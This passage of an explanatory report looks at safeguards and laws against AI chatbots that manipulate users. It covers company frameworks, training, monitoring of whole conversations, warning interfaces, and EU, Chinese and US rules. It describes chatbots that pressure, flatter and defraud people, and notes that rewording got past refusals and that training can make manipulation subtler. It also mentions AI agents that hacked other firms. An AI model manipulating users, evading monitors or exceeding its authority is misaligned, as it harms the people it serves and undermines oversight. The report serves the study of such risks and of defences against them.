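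Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially. One man's lost pension falls far below "severe scale". The April version added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, though so far only for weapons and for the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Google can also count the existence of equally capable, less well protected rival models as a reason in favour of a release. This marginal-risk reasoning lets every company treat its own contribution to the risk as small.

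Google thinks background checks and limits on access are enough protection against insiders for now. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions suggests that a company can overestimate such controls, though Google's may be stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes it overall but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

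OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. A model reached the "critical" level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category, saying the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that much of the response has to come from society but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI.

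Manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The category covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI calls it exploratory and sets no risk tiers for it, though it sets three for cyberattacks and three for biological and chemical weapons. The company prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand. That makes sense for propaganda, because whether an article is harmful often depends on who publishes it and why, but it makes less sense for a chatbot's own tendency to pressure people, which a test can detect.

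OpenAI defines severe harm to include any single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. In the earlier invented example, the takeover of a companion service would cost its users $200 million, a fifth of that amount.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and another of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework on 1 September. The stated reasons for the rewrite concern hacking, and nothing in them suggests that persuasion will return as a category.

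### Training against manipulative replies

Developers can train a model to avoid guilt trips, flattery and false urgency by rating such replies poorly. GPT-5.4 scored much better than GPT-4o on a test of delusion-related behaviour, which suggests that developers can reduce at least one kind of harmful influence, though the test can't show which change in training was responsible. Training against manipulation can also make it subtler, as it sometimes did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

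To rate replies, people have to agree on which ones are manipulative. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers separately labelled the tactics and hidden aims in 100 chatbot replies. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two specialists on the same project disagree this often, a model trained on such labels will learn partly from their mistakes.

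Developers also write down how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which it updated in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. Hard cases are common in manipulation. For example, a chatbot that urges a frightened man to see a doctor should probably appeal to his feelings, and one that never did so would be a poor companion. Training can also go too far, which may be why Gemini became dull on medical subjects.

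Training can teach a model to refuse some hostile instructions, but Zhan and colleagues got past the refusals by rewording their instructions. Training also doesn't stop someone who can change the model itself. Google acknowledges that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may let people remove any safeguard it has.

### Monitoring whole conversations

Providers can monitor their chatbots for misuse while people are using them. Filters that check single messages can miss a romance scam entirely, so the obvious remedy is to examine whole conversations. A question about someone's savings looks innocent on its own but more suspicious when it follows two weeks of affection and comes just before a link to an investment platform.

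A working monitor is hard to build, however. In a small pilot, the DISARM researchers had a language model identify manipulative tactics from the text, and its agreement with their own labels was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The researchers did not agree closely with each other either. Detecting only fraud is easier than identifying 17 separate tactics.

A provider also has evidence beyond the text of the conversation. When an operator rents a model, the provider can read the system prompt and check whether the chatbot's advice serves an aim that the user doesn't know about. It can also monitor the model's internal calculations. OpenAI has begun doing this to catch dangerous behaviour by its most capable models, and Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing required. At that rate, the earlier estimate for a year of conversation would rise from $20 to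 $24. OpenAI did not design the system to detect manipulation of users, so this shows only that close monitoring is affordable.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To protect what the widower says about his wife, the company would have to analyse it, and a dishonest employee could use any file of flagged conversations as a list of vulnerable people. Monitoring doesn't cover models that criminals run themselves, and it offers little protection when the company is the one exploiting its users.

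### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Honest companies can add AI labels quickly and at little cost, but the International AI Safety Report finds that these labels have not been shown to reduce content's manipulative effects. Two experiments described earlier are consistent with this, although they tested other kinds of notices. Neither a warning about the chatbot's aim nor a "sponsored" label on books made a clear difference.

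An AI label doesn't show whose interests the chatbot serves. The widower has always known that he is talking to a program, so a label would give him no new information. For the woman with the false engineer, a label would probably end the fraud, because the fraud depends on her believing that he is real. But the fraudster controls the profile and will not add one. Developers could train their models to identify themselves as AI regardless of the operator's instructions. The three commercial models in Gressel and colleagues' test did not do this. Criminals would then have to switch to models without that training.

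Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. The DISARM researchers cite studies in which disclosure led people to give biased advice too much weight or to feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. For example, someone whose adviser admits to earning a commission may feel that rejecting the advice would amount to accusing the adviser.

### Warnings that name the tactic

The strongest result for any safeguard comes from the main experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT built a chat window that points out manipulation as it happens. They first tried a version on 12 people, who mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation but read short tags under the messages. In the final version, a notice interrupts the user after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot may be manipulative.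 From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlights the relevant phrase and explains the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. An optional summary, modelled on a nutrition label, covers the whole conversation.

In a test of the warnings, 488 Americans asked a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on one of eight everyday topics. The chatbot secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it nudged them towards risky decisions. About half of the participants had the warnings. Everyone had to send at least seven messages and rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

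| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 250 | 238 |
| Average shift towards the harmful belief, in points | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust that the chatbot meant well (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| How biased the advice seemed (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The warnings reduced the shift by 78%. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.9 to 16.3. People's intention to follow the advice also fell, but by less than their trust in the chatbot, so some still planned to follow advice from a chatbot they had come to doubt.

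Few of the people who saw the warnings confronted the chatbot. The researchers classified 1,927 messages from these people and found that about 40% contained no resistance, 28% disputed what the chatbot had said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. People who resisted less moved further towards the harmful belief, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

The main weakness is that the warnings were accurate by design. Before each reply, the chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface displayed that plan. A real fraudster won't reveal the plan, so the interface would have to depend on the kind of detector that performed barely better than chance in the pilot.

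The experiment also had no honest chatbot and no group that saw only a general warning, so it can't show whether people responded to the explanations or would have become just as wary after any alarming notice. If any alarming notice would do, false alarms could put people off good advice. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and reported less change. The eight topics were chosen from an earlier study as those on which people had shifted most, so the 15.3 points may be higher than usual.

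Participants also didn't use the interface for more than one conversation. The researchers point out that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly, and that the interface could reassure users that it is safe to continue. They suggest that the best outcome with a chatbot this hostile may be for the user to leave, which participants couldn't do before their seventh message.

### Breaks and limits on memory

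A chatbot can remind people to stop after an hour, or start a fresh conversation each day. DelusionEval offers some indirect support for such breaks, since models behaved worse when given more of a conversation. But a fresh start helps less if the service then gives the chatbot notes on earlier chats. Heavier users in Fang and colleagues' trial were more dependent, but shorter sessions might not have helped them. Breaks could protect people from accidental spirals and from careless companies, but a fraudster will leave them out.

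Limits on memory, such as the 30-day rule discussed earlier, mainly help if criminals take over a legitimate service. Judging by Kirk and colleagues' trial, these limits would do little to prevent attachment.

### Education

Education could in principle work against every hostile route, because users take what they learn with them. But familiarity with AI does not seem to protect people, according to the International AI Safety Report. The DISARM experiment fits that finding. Around four fifths of the participants used AI at least weekly, and on average they rated their understanding of it at 4.1 out of 5. Without the warnings, they still moved 15 points towards a harmful belief. However, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, though they may differ from other people in other ways.

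Practice at recognising particular tricks may work better than general knowledge. In what psychologists call inoculation, people see a weak or labelled example of a manipulative technique so that they can resist it later. The DISARM paper cites a review of such studies, including some on simple forewarnings, that found an average benefit of 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. The paper's own interface achieved 0.50, but it helped people during the conversation, whereas people have to remember a lesson until a fraudster contacts them. How long one lesson protects people is still unknown. A course on spotting guilt trips would also do little against a chatbot that persuades with dozens of plausible facts.

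### Measures against the four hostile routes

The table rates how much each measure could do against each route. The ratings are judgments, because researchers have tested few of these combinations.

| Measure | Operator with a covert goal | Chatbot posing as a human | Corrupting a trusted chatbot | Company exploiting its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Little: the goal comes later | Little: criminals can retrain a model | Little: the change comes later | Some, if outsiders test the product |
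| Company thresholds | Little below severe harm | Little below severe harm | Little: they rely on ordinary access controls | None if the company ignores them |
| Training | Some, on commercial models | Some, on commercial models | Little against an insider | None if the company trains for profit |
| Monitoring conversations | Some, if the provider reads the instructions | Some, on commercial accounts | Some, if insiders can't switch it off | Little |
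| AI labels | None: the user already knows | Large, but criminals omit them | None | None |
| Warnings that name tactics | Large, if a detector works | Large, if a detector works in messaging apps | Large, if a detector works | None if the company controls them |
| Breaks and memory limits | None: the operator ignores them | None | Some: a thief finds less | Little unless someone enforces them |
| Education | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |

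The argument's fifth premise, that defences do not keep pace, is strongest for criminals who run their own chatbots. Most of these measures belong to a particular product or provider, and an attacker can choose a different one. If warnings as good as DISARM's prevented 78% of the harm wherever people had them, and covered half of all hostile conversations, *d* in the earlier formula would be 39%. If attackers then switched to products without the warnings until only a tenth of hostile conversations were covered, *d* would fall to about 8%, even though the warnings worked as well as before.

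No one can say whether the safeguards in large companies' own chatbots are getting better or worse at stopping hostile operators. GPT-5.4 handles delusional users much better than GPT-4o did, so at least one company has made progress on unintended harm. But nobody has published a comparable series of tests of deliberate manipulation, in which each new generation of models receives the same hostile instructions.

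A company that wants to exploit its users controls every safeguard in its product except what users have learned for themselves. Better technology will not change that, so outsiders who can inspect the product and penalize the company must protect users.

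## What the law forbids and requires

The European Union directly bans harmful manipulation by AI. China regulates services that form emotional relationships with their users. The United States relies on state disclosure laws, general rules against fraud and unfair business practices, and private lawsuits.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies to providers, who put an AI system on the market, and deployers, who use one for anything beyond private purposes. The firm behind a companion app is normally its provider, even if it uses another company's model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities among nine banned practices, and both bans have applied since February 2025. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes a July 2026 amendment that postponed duties for high-risk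 systems but not these bans.

The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has three main elements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which don't bind courts, explain them in detail. Suppose the widower's chatbot has talked him into buying a share of the nonexistent fund.

The chatbot must have used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, like an image that flashes by too fast to notice. The Commission understands manipulation and deception much as defined earlier, and this chatbot's false claims about the fund were deceptive. Manipulation can count as "purposeful" even if no human intended it. The Commission mentions models that learn manipulative habits from their training data or from people's ratings, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A provider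 can avoid the ban if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions.

The technique must also distort the person's behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision and leading him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. An authority normally asks how an average member of the targeted group would react, but it can consider one particular person if the manipulation was tailored to him. An operator who had used what the widower had confided over a year could therefore not defend itself by arguing that most people would have seen through the pitch.

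Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The widower's case meets all these conditions if he invests a large part of his savings.

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. But the authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to decide, because these groups are presumed to be less able to protect themselves. This ban protects the widower only if the operator exploited a weakness that it covers. The European Commission gives deceptive investment schemes aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity as an example, but excludes loneliness because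 anyone can be lonely. If the operator exploited the loneliness of a mentally sharp man, only the first ban would apply.

### How much harm is significant

Many disputes will probably be about the word "significant", which the Act does not define. The European Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how it combines with other harms over time. A heart attack that someone has after following a wellness chatbot's dangerous advice would qualify, but bruises normally would not.

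Under the guidelines, the ban can cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent in a way that may lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover an app whose humanlike personality merely keeps people engaged and is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Most real apps probably lie between these examples, where the guidelines are least helpful.

The Commission takes the number of victims into account, but says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", so many small losses are not enough. If a guilt trip keeps a million users in a chat for five extra minutes, they lose about 83,000 hours between them, yet perhaps none of them has suffered significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues warn that minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

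*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also describes the threshold as high and some of the conditions as very subjective. A company that crosses the threshold faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) found in July that most member states were not on track to set up their authorities by the August deadline. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action under any of them. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) describes a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has since begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. That investigation concerns AI agents that hacked other firms, not manipulation, and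 lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

### Disclosure and the Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks earlier. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a plain notice at the start or a permanent badge near the text box is enough, but calling the chatbot an "assistant" or mentioning AI only in the terms and conditions is not. A provider can leave out the notice if it is obvious that the chatbot is AI, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover.

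AI agents must also disclose who they are acting for. Users learn more from this than from a simple AI label, but the experiments described earlier give little reason to expect disclosure alone to protect them.

The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how they can do this. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always examine, alongside cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code mainly covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, a description that fits a propaganda campaign much better than a fraud against one person.

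OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but must still meet the Act's requirements. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

### China's rules on humanlike chatbots

China published draft rules on humanlike AI in December 2025 and adopted the final version, known as the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026. Five government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued the final rules. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they came into force on 15 July.

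The scope narrowed slightly between the draft and the final text. The draft covered AI that simulates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally, as The Standard's *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human like interaction* reported. The final text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers such AI only if the emotional interaction is continuous. A companion chatbot clearly qualifies, but a bank's customer-service chatbot with a friendly name probably does not.

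Providers must assess the safety of their service and report to the provincial regulator before launch. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, they must do so again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Regulators can therefore look at a companion app before anyone complains about it. The final rules also prohibit content that could encourage minors to behave unsafely, according to *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026).

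The draft also prohibited providers from using misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and required them to step in when users showed signs of addiction. A service also had to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, according to 智通財經's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025). Only the final text binds companies, but these clauses show how strict Chinese regulators were prepared to be.

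The Chinese paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the final rules for defining terms unclearly, leaving it uncertain which companies they regulate, and using only one criterion to decide who is vulnerable. It proposes adding people's mental state as a criterion, which could help a grieving widower more than the European list does. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the draft with the laws of New York and California. According to 辛, the American laws let users decide about their own relationships with chatbots and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the product.

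### American state laws, federal powers and lawsuits

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human, and to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, emphasises that users injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim their actual losses or $1,000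 per violation, whichever is greater. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. SB 243 therefore doesn't in itself forbid a chatbot from making users feel guilty when they leave to go to bed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any unfair or deceptive business practice. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and protect children. The inquiry doesn't accuse any of them of breaking the law. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors but do much less for adults. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. His order cannot repeal a state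 law by itself. It also proposed a federal law that would override state rules, with an exception for child safety.

Lawsuits seem to have influenced companies more quickly than these measures have. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue suing Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of another teenager sued it over his death. The companies were also under pressure from regulators and journalists, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for these changes. Mills counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases. The harm in all these cases was unintended, and settlements set no precedent for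 deliberate manipulation.

### Three test cases

The table shows who would most likely be liable in three cases under each legal system.

| Case | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal's scam bot | The gang | The gang | The gang |
| A companion app that pressures users to stay | The provider, if significant harm is likely | The provider, on the draft's wording | The operator, if there is substantial injury |
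| A chatbot that repeats planted propaganda | Probably nobody | The chatbot's provider | Probably nobody |

The false engineer's request that a woman pay for his operation is fraud in all three legal systems. Prosecutors must prove who ran the chatbot and that they meant to deceive her for money. Under the European ban, an authority need only show that significant harm was likely, so it could act even if she paid nothing. It could also penalise someone who sells ready-made scam bots before anybody uses one. It could penalise the developer of the underlying model only if the developer had neglected reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse. China's rules on humanlike AI add little, because a scam gang does not register its chatbot with a regulator. In the United States, prosecutors could charge the gang with wire fraud. A 2019 California law also forbids using a bot to deceive people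 into a purchase while hiding that it is a bot. A gang in Cambodia, however, will probably go unpunished unless the local police act.

In the second case, the companion app answers a user's goodnight by complaining of loneliness. The European authority would have to show that this was likely to cause significant harm, which would be difficult if the user lost only ten minutes' sleep. European consumer law may be more effective because it bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if they cause no significant harm. Under the Commission's guidance, continuing to use a service counts as such a decision.

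The FTC must show substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which makes American law more flexible than the European ban on this point. But it does not ordinarily treat emotional harm alone as enough. As worded, China's draft rules would forbid a chatbot to keep arguing after a user says goodbye, whether or not anyone was harmed. All of these rules would be hard to apply to an app that asks an intriguing question just before the user thinks of leaving.

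In the third case, a popular chatbot repeats a false claim from the Pravda network. The European Commission treats incidental falsehoods as outside the ban, at least if the provider has warned users about errors and built in suitable safeguards. The propagandists published web pages, which is not in itself a use of AI. Even if they had used AI, an authority would still have to link a particular claim to a decision and to significant harm. In the United States, the Constitution protects most false political speech. Prosecutors can charge foreign agents who fail to register, but only if they can reach them.

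China is stricter with chatbot providers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI make providers responsible for the content their services produce, so a provider could be liable for a claim it never chose to spread. But officials decide which content is unlawful. They could use that power to suppress accurate reporting, and they are unlikely to use it against the state's own propaganda.

### Can the law reach criminals?

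A scam gang will ignore a duty to label its chatbot or assess its safety. But it still needs to reach people and receive their money, and the law can impose duties on the businesses that help it do so. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk that someone will deliberately manipulate their services. App stores must also collect and check the identity details of traders who sell to European consumers, which makes it harder to launch a fraudulent companion app anonymously.

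Payment services may be the most useful place to intervene, because a bank doesn't need to read a private conversation to notice that a pensioner is sending his savings to a new account. Since October 2024, British payment firms have normally had to refund people whom fraudsters trick into transferring money, up to £85,000. The sender's and the recipient's firms split the cost, so both have a reason to question a suspicious transfer. China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud also requires banks, telecom companies and internet services to look for signs of fraud. However, the British scheme doesn't cover cryptocurrency or payments abroad, and banks that are too cautious will delay legitimate transfers.

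### Proving slow harm

Harm that builds up over months is hard to prove because something else may have caused it. Suppose 10% of a companion app's users would have become depressed without it, and the app raises this to 12%. The app would then have caused one in six of the cases among its users, but no individual could show that theirs was probably one of them.

The law can make this easier. The European ban covers likely harm as well as actual harm, and the European Commission recognises that psychological harm may build up without being obvious at first. A new EU directive on defective products, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and medically recognised psychological damage. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so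 the widower could not use it to recover his savings.

A rule against specific conduct avoids much of the difficulty of proving harm. If the law requires a chatbot to stop when a user says goodbye, an inspector can test that in an afternoon, without having to show how the chatbot affected anyone's mental health.

### Therapy, teaching and advertising

Europe's bans on manipulation seem unlikely to catch a therapist's chatbot, a persistent tutor or an ordinary advertisement. The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly and that advertising is not inherently manipulative. It would allow a language course with subliminal techniques if learners know about them and freely agree. Subliminal techniques are also lawful in psychological treatment if the patient has explicitly consented and the treatment follows medical standards. Research before a product's release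 is exempt, but tests in real-world conditions are not.

The objection applies more strongly to the Chinese draft's clause on unreasonable decisions, which had no comparable threshold of harm. If a therapy chatbot encouraged a woman to leave a secure job that was making her ill, an official might consider her decision unreasonable. Rules about specific conduct are less likely to cause this problem. Such a rule could let a tutoring chatbot suggest one more exercise but require it to stop when the student said goodbye.
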